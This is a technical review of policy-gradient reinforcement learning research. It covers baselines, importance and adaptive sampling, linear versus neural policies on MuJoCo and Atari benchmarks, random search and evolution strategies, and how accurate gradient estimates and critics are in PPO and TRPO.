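Garg and colleagues left out PPO and A2C, a widely used actor-critic method, because such batch algorithms have many interacting parts that would make a careful analysis harder. The result may not carry over to these algorithms, because they average the gradient over many samples, which reduces the noise that drives the random walk. The effect of an optimistic critic does not depend on batch size, so it could still occur.

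### Changing how the agent samples

A baseline changes how an agent uses its samples, but the agent can also collect different samples by acting according to a separate sampling policy μ. Multiplying each gradient estimate by π(a)/μ(a), a correction called importance sampling, keeps the estimate unbiased. Chung and colleagues proved that with this correction, the natural policy gradient converges to the best arm of a bandit with any bounded baseline, provided that the agent keeps trying every arm. The smallest probability in μ may shrink over time, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/√t.

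The variance of this method depends on the current policy, so an average over policies can mislead. Chung and colleagues used a three-armed bandit and set μ to an equal mixture of the current policy and the uniform distribution. The variance was higher than with ordinary sampling when the policy was close to uniform, and much lower when the policy was nearly deterministic. They argue that only the variance at nearly deterministic policies matters for convergence, because that is where an agent gets stuck.

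Papini, Manganini and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling*, looked for the sampling policy with the least gradient variance. In theory, the agent should sample each trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in an episode) in proportion to its probability under the current policy times the length of the gradient estimate it produces. Suppose 1% of trajectories produce an estimate of 1 and the rest produce 0. Ordinary sampling draws a nonzero estimate once in 100 tries on average. The ideal sampler draws only the trajectories with nonzero estimates and weights each by 0.01, so every sample gives the exact average of 0.01.

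An agent usually cannot achieve this ideal, because it controls its actions but not the environment's response. Papini and colleagues therefore fitted the closest policy they could. Their convergence theory covers linear softmax policies and linear Gaussian ones, in which the average action is a weighted sum of state features. It makes the strong assumption that the ideal sampler is itself a policy of that form.

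Papini and colleagues used only linear Gaussian policies in their experiments. On the linear-quadratic regulator with a one-dimensional state, they compared ordinary and optimised sampling with the same total number of trajectories. Variance fell most at extreme policy parameters, and mostly with a version that reused earlier samples, which introduced some bias. They list only the best 20 settings for each of two series of tests. Among the listed settings that kept the estimate unbiased, just one had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero. The results on CartPole were more convincing, as optimised sampling led to faster learning than a leading variance-reduction method at all five batch sizes.

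Papini and colleagues also state that a baseline does not alter the convergence rate of the policy gradient. They measure convergence by counting the samples needed to reach a point where the gradient is nearly zero. A policy saturated on the wrong action is such a point, so an agent can converge quickly in this sense and still have failed. Their result therefore need not contradict that of Mei, Chung and colleagues, which is about something different.

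### Sampling error

In *On-Policy Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning Without On-Policy Sampling*, Corrado and Hanna (2023) kept the data as close as possible to what the current policy would produce on average. If a policy gives two actions equal probability, an agent that visits a state ten times will often take one action six times and the other four. They call this mismatch sampling error, and reduced it by making the agent favour whichever action it had taken too rarely.

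They illustrate the danger with two actions that have advantages of 20 and 15. If the agent takes the better action four times and the other six times, the totals are 80 and 90, and the gradient estimate favours the worse action. But the example exaggerates the need for special sampling. True advantages average to zero under the policy, so 20 and 15 must be action values with no baseline subtracted. Subtracting their average, 17.5, leaves 2.5 and −2.5, and every sample then moves the policy towards the better action.

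Corrado and Hanna's gridworld experiment is better evidence. The grid has 5 by 5 cells, with a goal worth 1 in one corner, a goal worth 0.5 in the opposite corner and the agent starting in the centre. At first the agent reaches both goals equally often, so an unlucky batch can steer it towards the worse one. Corrado and Hanna could compute the true gradient, and they confirmed that adaptive sampling brought the estimated gradient closer to it with fewer samples. Over 50 runs, ordinary sampling found the better goal about 77% of the time and adaptive sampling found it every time. This fits the account of Chung and colleagues, in which an early run of bad luck also starts a committal spiral.

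Corrado and Hanna then combined adaptive sampling with PPO and neural policies on six simulated robot tasks. Averaged over the tasks, it matched PPO's final performance with about 60% of the training data. Part of that gain could come from reusing old data, but adaptive sampling also beat a version of PPO that reused the same amount. On one task, Ant, standard PPO finished slightly ahead. The true gradient is not available for these tasks, so they estimated the mismatch between the data and the policy instead. By that measure, adaptive sampling had lower sampling error in five of the six tasks.

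### Linear estimates of action values

Noise in the returns can also affect the gradient through the critic. *Rates of Convergence of Performance Gradient Estimates Using Function Approximation and Bias* (Grudic and Ungar, 2001) compared two ways of estimating the policy gradient from the same number of observed returns. One used the returns directly, and the other used action values estimated by fitting a linear function to the returns.

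Their bounds on the variance after N independent estimates are proportional to 1/N for direct use and to ML/N for the fitted version, where M is the number of actions and L is the number of features per action. With two actions and eight features, the fitted version's bound is 16 times as large. Much as in the formula σ²d/n for a critic fitted by least squares, the bound grows because each additional weight fits some of the noise. In simulations with up to 14 actions, the fitted version's disadvantage grew with the number of actions, and over 100 training runs on a two-action problem, it learned the slowest.

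The result does not apply to every critic. Grudic and Ungar ran extra episodes to observe a return for every action at each step, which few agents can do. Their critic also did not use bootstrapping, the usual way for a critic to reduce variance.

They also reported that subtracting the average action value in each state reduces the variance by a factor of 1 − 1/M. This does not follow from their formula for the gradient, which sums over all actions, because a baseline cancels exactly in such a sum. Their proof adds the variances of the separate terms as if the terms' errors were independent. The lower variance in their simulations must therefore have another cause.

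### Tabular policies and shared features

| Study | Policy | What the experimenters knew or controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Chung and colleagues | Tabular | Equal variance at any given policy; exact action values in the main gridworld test |
| Mei, Chung and colleagues | Tabular | True values as baseline |
| Garg and colleagues | Tabular, then tile-coded, then a small network | Reward noise, starting policy and starting baseline in the bandits |
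| Papini and colleagues | Linear Gaussian, with weights shared across states | Total number of trajectories in the variance tests |
| Corrado and Hanna | Tabular, then neural | True gradient in the gridworld only |
| Grudic and Ungar | Normalised Gaussian functions shared across states | Number of observed returns |

The experiments that held variance fixed all used tabular policies. They refute the claim that baselines matter only through variance, because one counterexample is enough, but they do not show which baseline will work best when actions or states share features. The committal-update explanation relies on each pull changing only the pulled arm's parameter. With shared features, three arms could instead have a single weight, with feature 2 for the best arm, 1 for the second-best and 0 for the worst. While the policy favours the worst arm, an update that raises the second-best arm's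 score would raise the best arm's score by twice as much, so committing to the second-best arm could lead the agent to the best one. Other features could make the problem worse. The formula for b* holds for any softmax policy, so an experimenter could repeat the comparison of b* + e and b* − e with tile-coded features in a small gridworld, where the action values can still be computed exactly.

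## Linear and neural policies compared on the same benchmarks

Bandits and gridworlds are small by design, so a linear policy that does well on them may still perform much worse than a neural network on harder problems. Researchers have tested this on the standard locomotion tasks of deep reinforcement learning, which run in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The agent applies torques to the joints of a simulated body and earns reward mainly for moving forwards. In 2017 and 2018, linear policies scored about as well on these tasks as the neural policies of the time.

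### Natural policy gradients on six locomotion tasks

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained two simple kinds of policy. Joint torques are continuous, so both are Gaussian policies and not softmax policies. The linear one draws its action from a normal distribution,

a ~ N(Ws + c, σ²)

where s holds the joint positions, joint velocities and similar readings, and training adjusts W, c and σ. The second kind, the radial-basis or RBF policy, first passes s through sine functions with fixed random weights and then takes weighted sums of the results. It is equivalent to a network with one hidden layer whose first layer never changes.

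The score of a linear Gaussian policy with respect to W is (a − Ws − c)sᵀ/σ². Its typical size is proportional to 1/σ, so it grows as the policy becomes more certain, whereas a softmax policy's score for its most likely action shrinks. The locomotion results therefore do not test the bandit findings about saturation and committal updates.

Rajeswaran and colleagues used the natural policy gradient, with a step-size rule that fixes how far the policy moves in each update. They compared their results with the scores a public website listed for neural policies trained by trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a closely related method.

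| Task | Linear policy | RBF policy | Neural policy (TRPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The linear policy beat the network only on Swimmer. It came within 1% on Hopper and Humanoid and trailed by 6% to 14% on the other three tasks. The RBF policy beat the network on five of the six tasks. These scores are for agents that always take the policy's mean action. When agents sample their actions instead, the RBF policy beats the network on only three tasks.

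Rajeswaran and colleagues also counted the episodes each method needed to reach a threshold score. The linear policy needed fewer than TRPO on three tasks, and either it or the RBF policy needed fewer on four. But they set the threshold at 90% of the linear policy's final score, so the count doesn't reflect whether a network eventually scores higher.

### Policies that worked only near their usual path

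In the standard tasks, every episode starts from almost the same posture, and several tasks end the episode when the body falls, so the agent sees only a narrow band of states. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that the trained walker walked well if it started upright and close to its normal gait, but a small push made it fall, and it could not get up. The swimmer could not turn back when the researchers changed its heading. They called such policies "trajectory centric". Razin and colleagues later isolated this overfitting to narrow starting states in the linear-quadratic regulator.

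They then changed the tasks. Some episodes started with the walker lying on the ground, and the swimmer and ant started facing random directions. Episodes no longer ended after a fall, and the reward encouraged recovery. Trained this way, the hopper and walker learned to get up, and the swimmer learned to turn. They also tested policies with half-second pushes and sudden changes of heading, neither of which had occurred in training. Training from varied starting states was important for the best results in these tests.

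On the modified walker, an RBF policy with 500 features scored best, followed by a fully connected network. The linear policy could get up and move forwards, but its gait was less efficient.

One NIPS reviewer of *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017) found it unsurprising that a linear policy does well in a narrow range of states. Calculus supports this objection because any smooth controller is nearly linear over a small enough region. If the body stays close to one gait cycle, a linear policy may need little more than a good local approximation. The reviewer suggested a test with camera images as input.

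That reviewer also asked for experiments to separate the effect of the simple policies from that of the training method. An appendix partly addresses this by showing that, without the special step-size rule, the best step size for one task often made training diverge on another. But the main table compares simple policies trained by one group with networks trained by others, so it mixes differences in policy with differences in training. Rajeswaran and colleagues say they could match the published network scores themselves but used the published ones for objectivity.

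Another reviewer disputed the paper's claim that Q-learning, which learns action values off-policy, is guaranteed to converge with linear features. The reviewer was right, because linear critics can diverge on off-policy data, as in Baird's counterexample.

### Random search over linear policies

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning*, dispensed with the policy gradient altogether. Their policy has no randomness: the action is a matrix M times the state. Their method, augmented random search, repeats four steps:

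1. Draw N random matrices δ of the same shape as M.
2. Run one episode with M + νδ and one with M − νδ for each δ, where ν is a small number.
3. Keep the b matrices δ for which the better of the two episodes earned the most.
4. Move M along each of these in proportion to the difference between its two returns:

M ← M + (α / (b σ_R)) Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the returns used in the update. Dividing by it keeps the steps from growing as returns become more sensitive to small changes in M. The method also rescales each component of the state to a similar range. Without this, Mania and colleagues could not train the humanoid.

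| Task | Episodes to threshold: linear, natural gradient | Episodes: network, TRPO | Episodes: linear, random search | Best average return from random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1,450 | Not reached | 427 | 365 |
| Hopper | 13,920 | 10,000 | 1,973 | 3,909 |
| HalfCheetah | 11,250 | 4,250 | 1,707 | 6,722 |
| Walker2d | 36,840 | 14,250 | 24,000 | 11,389 |
| Ant | 39,240 | 73,500 | 20,800 | 5,146 |
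| Humanoid | about 130,000 | Unknown | 142,600 | 11,600 |

The returns for Walker2d and Humanoid were well above any others that Mania and colleagues knew of in 2018. These returns show that very good linear policies exist for both tasks, but not that training finds them reliably, because each return is the best over all the settings tried and three random seeds.

Mania and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 100 new seeds, using the settings that had worked best. The method succeeded in about 70% of runs, but in only 20% on Walker2d. Some humanoids hopped on one leg, walked backwards or moved in a swirl. At a 20% success rate, three given seeds would all succeed only 0.8% of the time, yet all three of the original Walker2d runs had reached the threshold. This was probably because Mania and colleagues had picked the settings that did best on those same three seeds, as was common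 practice. They concluded that standard evaluations, including their own first one, were too optimistic. They also pointed out that published episode counts leave out the episodes spent on tuning.

### Single-layer policies and the tasks where they failed

Wong, de Nobel and colleagues (2024) covered more tasks and stronger deep methods in *Solving Deep Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Linear Policy Networks*. They trained single-layer policies with three evolution strategies, which try many randomly perturbed copies of the weights and shift towards those that score best. For comparison, they ran PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and rewards the policy for staying random. They ran each method with its usual networks and again with the hidden layers removed. The table lists average results over five runs and shows only the best of the three evolution strategies for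 each task.

| Task | Weights in the linear policy | Linear, evolution strategy | Linear, PPO | Network, PPO | Network, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | −668 | −955 | −805 | −125 |
| CartPole | 8 | 500 | 197 | 500 | – |
| Swimmer | 16 | 315 | 33 | 62 | 50 |
| Hopper | 33 | 2,913 | 910 | 2,938 | 3,620 |
| HalfCheetah | 102 | 4,873 | 2,254 | 2,566 | 14,662 |
| Walker2d | 102 | 2,545 | 490 | 4,003 | 3,790 |
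| Ant | 216 | 2,819 | 4,467 | 2,904 | 6,372 |
| Humanoid | 6,392 | 830 | 3,561 | 2,490 | 7,282 |

The evolution strategies solved CartPole almost at once and did far better than the networks on Swimmer. They failed on Pendulum, as did PPO's network. They beat PPO on HalfCheetah, but got only a third of SAC's return there, less than half on Ant, and about a ninth on Humanoid. Some of the linear Humanoid policies eventually reached a return of about 8,000, above SAC's average, but the fastest of these runs took 50 million steps to pass 6,000, whereas SAC's fastest took 1 million.

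Wong and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are often ineffective at training linear policies, and suspect that the many local optima are the cause. Their CartPole result needs a different explanation, because plain REINFORCE reliably trained Santana's linear softmax policy, which has the same eight weights. PPO's critic is a more likely cause. Without hidden layers, it is a linear function of the raw state. The value of a CartPole state falls whether the pole leans left or right, which no linear function can represent.

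They also trained linear policies on nine Atari games, using the 128 bytes of the console's memory as input instead of the screen. The evolution strategies' average scores beat DQN's 2015 scores in two games, Atlantis and Boxing. In Space Invaders, a policy with 768 weights tied with a network that had about 1.5 million. In Seaquest, though, the best average was 959 against DQN's 5,286, and in Enduro it was 69 against 302. DQN had to extract the positions of objects from pixels, whereas the linear policies could often read them from memory. Matching DQN's score therefore does not show that a linear policy could replace the whole network.

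### How the ranking of algorithms depends on the number of parameters

Random search and evolution strategies explore in parameter space by changing the weights at random and measuring how the return changes. Policy-gradient methods explore in action space by trying different actions, then use the policy's formula to work out how to change the weights. *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space* (Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, 2019) analyses when each approach needs fewer samples.

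Suppose the policy has d parameters. A search in parameter space picks a random direction u of length 1, runs the policy with parameters θ + δu and θ − δu, and estimates the gradient as

g = (d / 2δ) (J₊ − J₋) u

Each pair of episodes measures the slope in only one direction. When the number of dimensions, d, is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient (the squared cosine of the angle between them averages 1/d), so the search needs more episodes as d grows.

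A search in action space perturbs an action with p components at one randomly chosen step and observes the later cost. The chain rule then converts the effect of the action into a gradient for the weights:

∇J = Σ_t (∂a_t/∂θ) (∂Q/∂a_t)

The agent can compute the first factor exactly from the policy's formula, so it needs trial and error only for the second, which has p components regardless of how many weights the policy has. But the method perturbs only one of the H steps in an episode and multiplies the result by H to account for all of them, which amplifies the noise.

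Leaving out constants, Vemula and colleagues bounded the number of samples needed to bring the expected squared length of the gradient down to ε:

parameter space: d²/ε³  action space: p²H⁴/ε⁴

The bounds assume a smooth objective and a total cost that does not grow with H. The bound for parameter space is lower than the bound for action space when d is less than pH²/√ε, and higher when d is greater.

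The experiments by Vemula and colleagues followed the same pattern. In one, the agent had to name handwritten digits and learned only whether each answer was right. This task has one step and one action (p = H = 1), but the convolutional network has 21,840 weights. REINFORCE clearly beat augmented random search. In a linear regression task where the learner sees only its loss, random search got worse as the number of inputs rose, while REINFORCE did not. They then trained linear policies on Swimmer and HalfCheetah with different horizons. Action-space exploration did better on short episodes, but by H = 200 random search did much better. They argue that this explains the success of random search on the MuJoCo benchmarks, where policies have few weights and episodes last up to 1,000 steps.

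The ranking of two algorithms on linear policies can therefore reverse on a large network, because d changes. Wong and colleagues' results include such a reversal among linear policies alone. The evolution strategies beat linear PPO on every task in the table where the policy had 102 weights or fewer, but linear PPO won on Ant, with 216 weights, and Humanoid, with 6,392. The number of weights may not be the only cause, because the tasks differ in other ways and the evolution strategies trained on a reward without the usual bonus for staying upright.

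The bounds poorly predict where the reversal happens. For HalfCheetah, with six torques and 1,000 steps, p²H⁴ is about 4 × 10¹³. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,702 weights, so d² is about 3 × 10⁷, and the bounds predict that parameter-space search needs about a million times less data. But in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), evolution strategies on neural policies needed up to ten times as much data as TRPO to match it on MuJoCo tasks. The discrepancy arises partly because both formulas are upper limits, which real algorithms can beat, and partly because the action-space method in the analysis has no baseline or critic to reduce its variance, as TRPO does.

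Large language models are a more striking exception. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion parameters, perturbing all the weights and using just 30 perturbed copies per update. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 10% accuracy to 60.5%. The best result from PPO or GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question, was 32.5%. Evolution strategies also did better on the other six models. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) reports that evolution strategies and GRPO change the weights differently but reach similar accuracy, so the large lead on Countdown may not be typical.

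The number of parameters, d, may be the wrong quantity to use in this argument for a pretrained model. If the reward is sensitive to only k directions in parameter space, random movement in the other directions does no harm, and k replaces d. An experimenter who finds that one algorithm beats another on linear policies can repeat the comparison at several network sizes to test how far the ranking holds.

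### Two readings of a tie

When a linear policy performs as well as a neural network, the benchmark may be too easy to distinguish them, or the network's extra capacity may be unnecessary for this kind of problem. On a harder version of the benchmark, the linear policy should fall behind in the first case but keep up in the second.

On the modified walker, the linear policy did worse than the network, which supports the first reading. But the policy with 500 fixed random features beat the network, so the harder task needed more features than the raw state provides, though those features didn't have to be learned. This holds for tasks where the inputs are already joint angles and velocities, but it may not hold for images.

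A linear policy can also tie with a network because the network was poorly trained, as happened on HalfCheetah in 2017. The standard of comparison then was TRPO's score of 4,800, which a linear policy could come close to. The later SAC network averaged 14,662, more than twice the best linear result of Mania and colleagues, though on a newer version of the task. On Swimmer, the networks scored far below the linear policies. Lack of capacity cannot be the reason, because a network can closely approximate any linear policy over the states that matter.

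When a linear and a neural policy score about the same, enlarging the network does not reliably put the neural policy ahead. *Policy as Data* (2026) reports that doubling the width of PPO's network often lowered its MuJoCo scores. *RN-D* (2026) reports that wider policies learned faster on Humanoid but did not always reach higher final scores.

An experiment in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the learned representation and the controller separately, with 16, 32 and 64 features. Raising the rank of the representation, meaning the number of independent dimensions it can use, increased the returns of neural PPO. Linear controllers did better than small networks, which are more flexible, in 69 of 70 paired comparisons.

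### Linear policies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since used fixed random features to control a real robot as well as simulated walkers. In *RANDPOL*, Liu, Jain and Nguyen (2025) trained the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, to walk and turn at commanded speeds. They trained only the last, linear layers of the policy and critic, which have 5,225 parameters, compared with 377,241 trainable parameters for a standard PPO network. The controller worked on the physical robot without further training.

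In simulation, however, the PPO network was clearly better, with an average reward over five runs of 31.4, against 21.8 for the random-feature policy. The two were fairly close at following the commanded forward speed, but the random-feature policy's error in turning speed was almost twice as large (0.39 against 0.22 radians per second). The random-feature policy had about twice as much simulated experience, because it collected 50 steps per update and PPO collected only 24. The two methods also used different learning rates, so capacity may not account for the whole gap.

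Linear policies have also performed worse than other compact models. *Multilinear Tensor Low-Rank Approximation for Policy-Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a linear policy with radial-basis features as the baseline on classic control problems. Policies built from low-rank tensors, which had more parameters than the baseline, earned higher returns and in most cases learned much faster.

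Some recent designs use a linear policy as part of a larger controller. In *Ground contact and reaction force sensing for linear policy control* (2025), a gait generator moves a robot's feet along preset curves, and a linear policy trained by augmented random search adjusts the curves and foot positions. Augmented random search is also still used to train non-linear models. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) uses it to train a biologically structured controller, partly because the method does not require differentiating through the simulator.

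In *ControlHarbor*, the most recent direct comparison, Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents an hour to write a controller without neural networks. The target was 90% of a neural policy's return. On the hopper and the walker, the agents' best controllers were linear policies whose weights they had found by search. The inputs included a clock synchronized with the gait, and the weights for the two legs mirrored each other. On the hopper, the linear policy's return was 3,450, or 98% of that of a network trained with TD3, another deep actor-critic method. On the walker, it was 5,265, compared with the network's 4,701. Only one of nine sessions met the target on the hopper, and only three of nine did on the walker.

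Wei and colleagues then made the torso 20% heavier, cut friction by 30%, weakened the motors by 20% or raised gravity by 10%. The two best linear policies failed every trial under each of the four changes, although a few other linear policies survived some of them. The TD3 network for the hopper always fell with less friction or weaker motors, and the one for the walker fell with weaker motors. For both kinds of policy, a high score on the standard task did not imply a robust gait, as Rajeswaran and colleagues had warned nine years earlier.

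The controllers that met the target on the humanoid were all designs from the robotics literature rather than linear policies. One such design, SIMBICON, steps through a sequence of target poses and corrects foot placement to keep balance. When the task also required robustness, one SIMBICON controller scored 6,027, more than the 5,579 of a network trained with SAC, and stayed up in at least 94% of trials under each change, including a sideways push. Networks trained on varied physics failed that test, but one of them withstood stronger pushes that no controller the agents wrote could withstand.

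## Measurements of gradients and critics in deep networks

Benchmark scores show how well a trained agent performs, but not how accurate its gradient estimates were during training. To measure that accuracy for a deep network that controls a simulated robot, researchers have to estimate the true gradient from far more data than the agent uses. Those who did so found noisy gradients and inaccurate critics in agents that still learned well.

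### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of gradient quality is cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, but this matters little in practice because common optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the gradient's scale.

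Researchers freeze the policy, then either collect several independent batches and compare their gradients, or collect one very large batch and treat its gradient as the true gradient.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, derived a formula for the expected similarity to the true gradient when the agent averages over B trajectories:

expected cosine ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

The alignment c is the cosine between the estimate's mean and the true gradient, so it falls below 1 if bias turns the mean away from the true gradient. The noise scale ν is the variance of a single-trajectory estimate divided by the squared length of the mean. Increasing the number of trajectories B reduces ν/B but cannot raise the estimate's cosine with the true gradient above c.

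By the same reasoning, the cosine between two independent estimates is about 1/(1 + ν/B). This expression does not contain c, so comparing estimates with each other cannot detect bias. If there is no bias, the cosine between two estimates is the square of their cosine with the true gradient, so 0.04 between estimates corresponds to 0.2 with the true gradient.

A low cosine similarity can still be informative when there are many parameters. A policy for Humanoid with two hidden layers of 64 units has about 29,000 parameters, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.006 in absolute value, so a similarity of 0.1 is far above chance.

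Both methods need extra data, and the similarity scores are noisy. In language-model training, *GradAlign* (2026) reports that two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.30 when based on 32 responses per problem and 0.79 when based on 512.

*Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It keeps running averages of each gradient component and of its square during ordinary training, and estimates the variance as the mean square minus the squared mean. But the policy changes while the averages accumulate, so the variance estimate also includes real changes in the gradient. The running mean is also still noisy. With a smoothing constant of 0.9, for example, it is about as noisy as an average of 19 batches. If the variance of one batch's gradient is 1,000 times the squared length of the true gradient, the running mean is about seven times as long as the true gradient.

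### Gradient estimates in PPO and TRPO

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) used both methods on PPO and TRPO agents in three MuJoCo tasks. The agents collected about 2,000 state-action pairs for each update. For the reference gradient on Humanoid, the hardest task, Ilyas and colleagues used ten million pairs, as many as an agent collects in nearly 4,900 updates.

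Estimates from 2,000 pairs had low similarity to the reference, sometimes zero or negative. Similarity was lower on Humanoid than on Walker2d and Hopper, and it fell as training progressed. The agents nevertheless kept improving, and their rewards were still far below the maximum.

Part of the reason is that 2,000 pairs from a few episodes contain much less information than 2,000 independent samples. Episodes also get longer as the agent learns not to fall. Once they last 1,000 steps, a batch contains only two episodes. *Not All Transitions Matter* (2026) reports related evidence. PPO agents trained on a random subset of each batch reached the same final performance as agents trained on all of it.

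The one-step bound from optimisation theory is consistent with learning from such noisy gradients. At the best step size, the bound guarantees a gain proportional to the squared cosine between an unbiased estimate and the true gradient. An agent with a cosine of 0.1 is therefore guaranteed only 1% of the gain per step that an exact gradient would guarantee, but the agent can take thousands of steps.

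Under the bound, less noise permits larger steps, but Ilyas and colleagues report that better gradient estimates can require lower learning rates and can lead to degenerate behaviour. Adam may be part of the reason. It keeps the size of each update roughly constant, so accurate updates that point in similar directions move the policy further than noisy ones that partly cancel.

### Inaccurate value networks

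Ilyas and colleagues also examined the value network, the deep counterpart of the linear critic. On Walker2d, it fitted its bootstrapped training targets well, even on held-out data, but its predictions differed by about 50% from the policy's actual returns. *VinePPO* (2024) reports that value networks are often imprecise in language-model training too.

A linear critic that bootstraps has a similar problem, since TD converges to a solution that is not the best fit to the true values. The deep agent's policy was also changing, and Ilyas and colleagues did not measure how much of the error came from each cause.

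They then compared three baselines on Walker2d and Hopper: the agent's value network, zero, and a "true" value function fitted to five million pairs from the current policy. The true value function gave much lower gradient variance than the value network. The value network gave lower variance than the zero baseline, but with 2,000 pairs the difference was small. Even so, agents trained without a baseline earned almost ten times less reward.

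One explanation is that small improvements in the gradient add up over many updates. Another is committal updates, which Chung and colleagues studied. Returns on these locomotion tasks are mostly positive, so without a baseline most updates would be committal, unless the code re-centres the returns in each batch. Ilyas and colleagues did not test whether committal updates caused the loss.

Even a perfect value network, used as the baseline, would not generally minimise the variance of the policy-gradient estimate, as *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) also points out. It can give a higher variance than using no baseline.

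*ABC* (2026) shows this for the two-action bandit with rewards 1 and 0. If p is the probability of the better action, the variance is p(1 − p)³ without a baseline and p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² with the exact value as baseline. The value baseline increases the variance when p exceeds 2/3, and at p = 0.9 it makes the variance 64 times as high.

Ilyas and colleagues saw no such reversal, but their tasks were a poor test of it. Zero is a good baseline in this bandit because the worse action's reward is zero. In their walking tasks, a robot that walks well earns a large return whichever action it takes next, so a baseline of zero is far too low.

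### The surrogate objective and the true reward

PPO and TRPO do not maximise expected reward directly. They collect data with the current policy, π_old, and then adjust a new policy π to increase a surrogate objective, the average over that data of

(π(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) × estimated advantage

If the advantages are exact, the gradient of the surrogate at π_old equals the policy gradient. Away from π_old the two can differ, because the surrogate still uses the states and advantages of the old policy. TRPO therefore limits the average change in the action probabilities. PPO clips the probability ratio, so that pushing it beyond a set range does not increase the surrogate further.

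Ilyas and colleagues compared the surrogate with the true reward along each update direction, using a million state-action pairs to estimate the reward at each point. Early in training, the two rose and fell together. Later, steps that increased the surrogate often reduced the true reward. With several orders of magnitude more data for the update, TRPO's direction matched the true reward much better, but PPO's steps still led to lower reward. Sampling noise may therefore explain most of TRPO's mismatch, but not PPO's.

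Clipping also fails to keep the policy within its intended range. In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) found that standard PPO repeatedly exceeded its ratio limit on Hopper. Once a large step takes the ratio outside the range, clipping can remove the gradient that would bring it back. PPO stayed within the limit when it made only one pass over each batch, but earned less reward.

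A bandit cannot reproduce the mismatch between surrogate and reward, because with one state and exact advantages, the surrogate equals the true improvement in expected reward for every new policy. Reproducing the mismatch would require at least a small gridworld, where changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits.

### Where the variance comes from

A baseline can depend on the action as well as the state if the algorithm adds back the expected contribution that it subtracts. Several groups had reported that learned baselines of this kind reduced variance and improved learning. George Tucker and colleagues examined these reports in 2018 in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*. They split the variance of a gradient estimate ĝ into three parts:

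Var[ĝ] = E[Var(ĝ | s,a)] + E[Var(E[ĝ | s,a] | s)] + Var(E[ĝ | s])

From left to right, the terms are the variance from chance events after the action, from the choice of action, and from the choice of state. An action-dependent baseline b(s,a) can reduce only the variance from the choice of action. It is constant for a given state and action, so it cannot reduce the variance from later events, and it leaves the expected gradient in each state unchanged, so it cannot reduce the variance from the choice of state. A state-dependent baseline has usually removed some of the variance from the choice of action already. If what remains is 5% of the total, even a perfect action-dependent baseline leaves the other 95%.

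Tucker and colleagues found that, on common benchmark tasks, learned action-dependent baselines did not reduce variance more than a state-dependent baseline did. They then read the code behind the earlier results and found that subtle departures from the published methods explained the reported gains.

A bandit with fixed rewards would exaggerate the benefit of an action-dependent baseline. It has one state and no later events, so all the variance comes from the choice of action, and a perfect action-dependent baseline would remove it. Gridworld experiments with exact action values also exaggerate the benefit, but less so, because they exclude the variance from later events.

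### Agents with better critics

If inaccurate critics hold agents back, improving the critic should help. In *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search*, Marchesini and Amato (2023) periodically copied the value network and added small random changes to half of the copies and large ones to the rest. They measured each copy's prediction error on data the agent had already collected and kept the one with the lowest error.

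With this search, PPO's average return over 25 runs rose on all five tasks, by 8% to 36%. On Hopper, the critic's error fell and the similarity between gradient estimates rose by about 0.1. Marchesini and Amato suggest that the gap between theory and practice may be smaller than Ilyas and colleagues concluded.

Their gradient measurements are weaker evidence than the returns they reported. They compared gradient estimates with each other and interpreted the result as closeness to the true gradient, but this comparison cannot reveal bias. The agents with and without the search had also learned different policies by the time of the measurement, and one policy's gradient may be easier to estimate than the other's.

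Wang and colleagues improved the critic by training it for more steps on each batch of data. With their settings, PPO takes 320 gradient steps on the value network per batch, whereas the plain policy gradient with a learned baseline takes one. They increased the plain method's value steps but kept its single policy step. With 50 or more value steps, the plain method matched PPO on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker and beat it on Ant and Humanoid, in five runs per task. The critic's error shrank as the number of value steps rose.

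The comparison within the plain method is more convincing than the comparison with PPO. PPO's default settings worked poorly on Ant and Humanoid, where it did much better with larger minibatches and fewer passes over the data. The plain method also used a higher learning rate on four of the five tasks.

In another test, Wang and colleagues turned off bootstrapping, so that the critic served only as a baseline. The plain method with a well-trained critic lost about 10% of its return on Hopper, Walker and HalfCheetah, while PPO lost more than 40% on Walker and HalfCheetah. An accurate baseline therefore seems to account for much of the plain method's success. Many linear test beds would not show this effect, because experimenters solve for the critic by least squares or compute exact values, so the critic is never undertrained.

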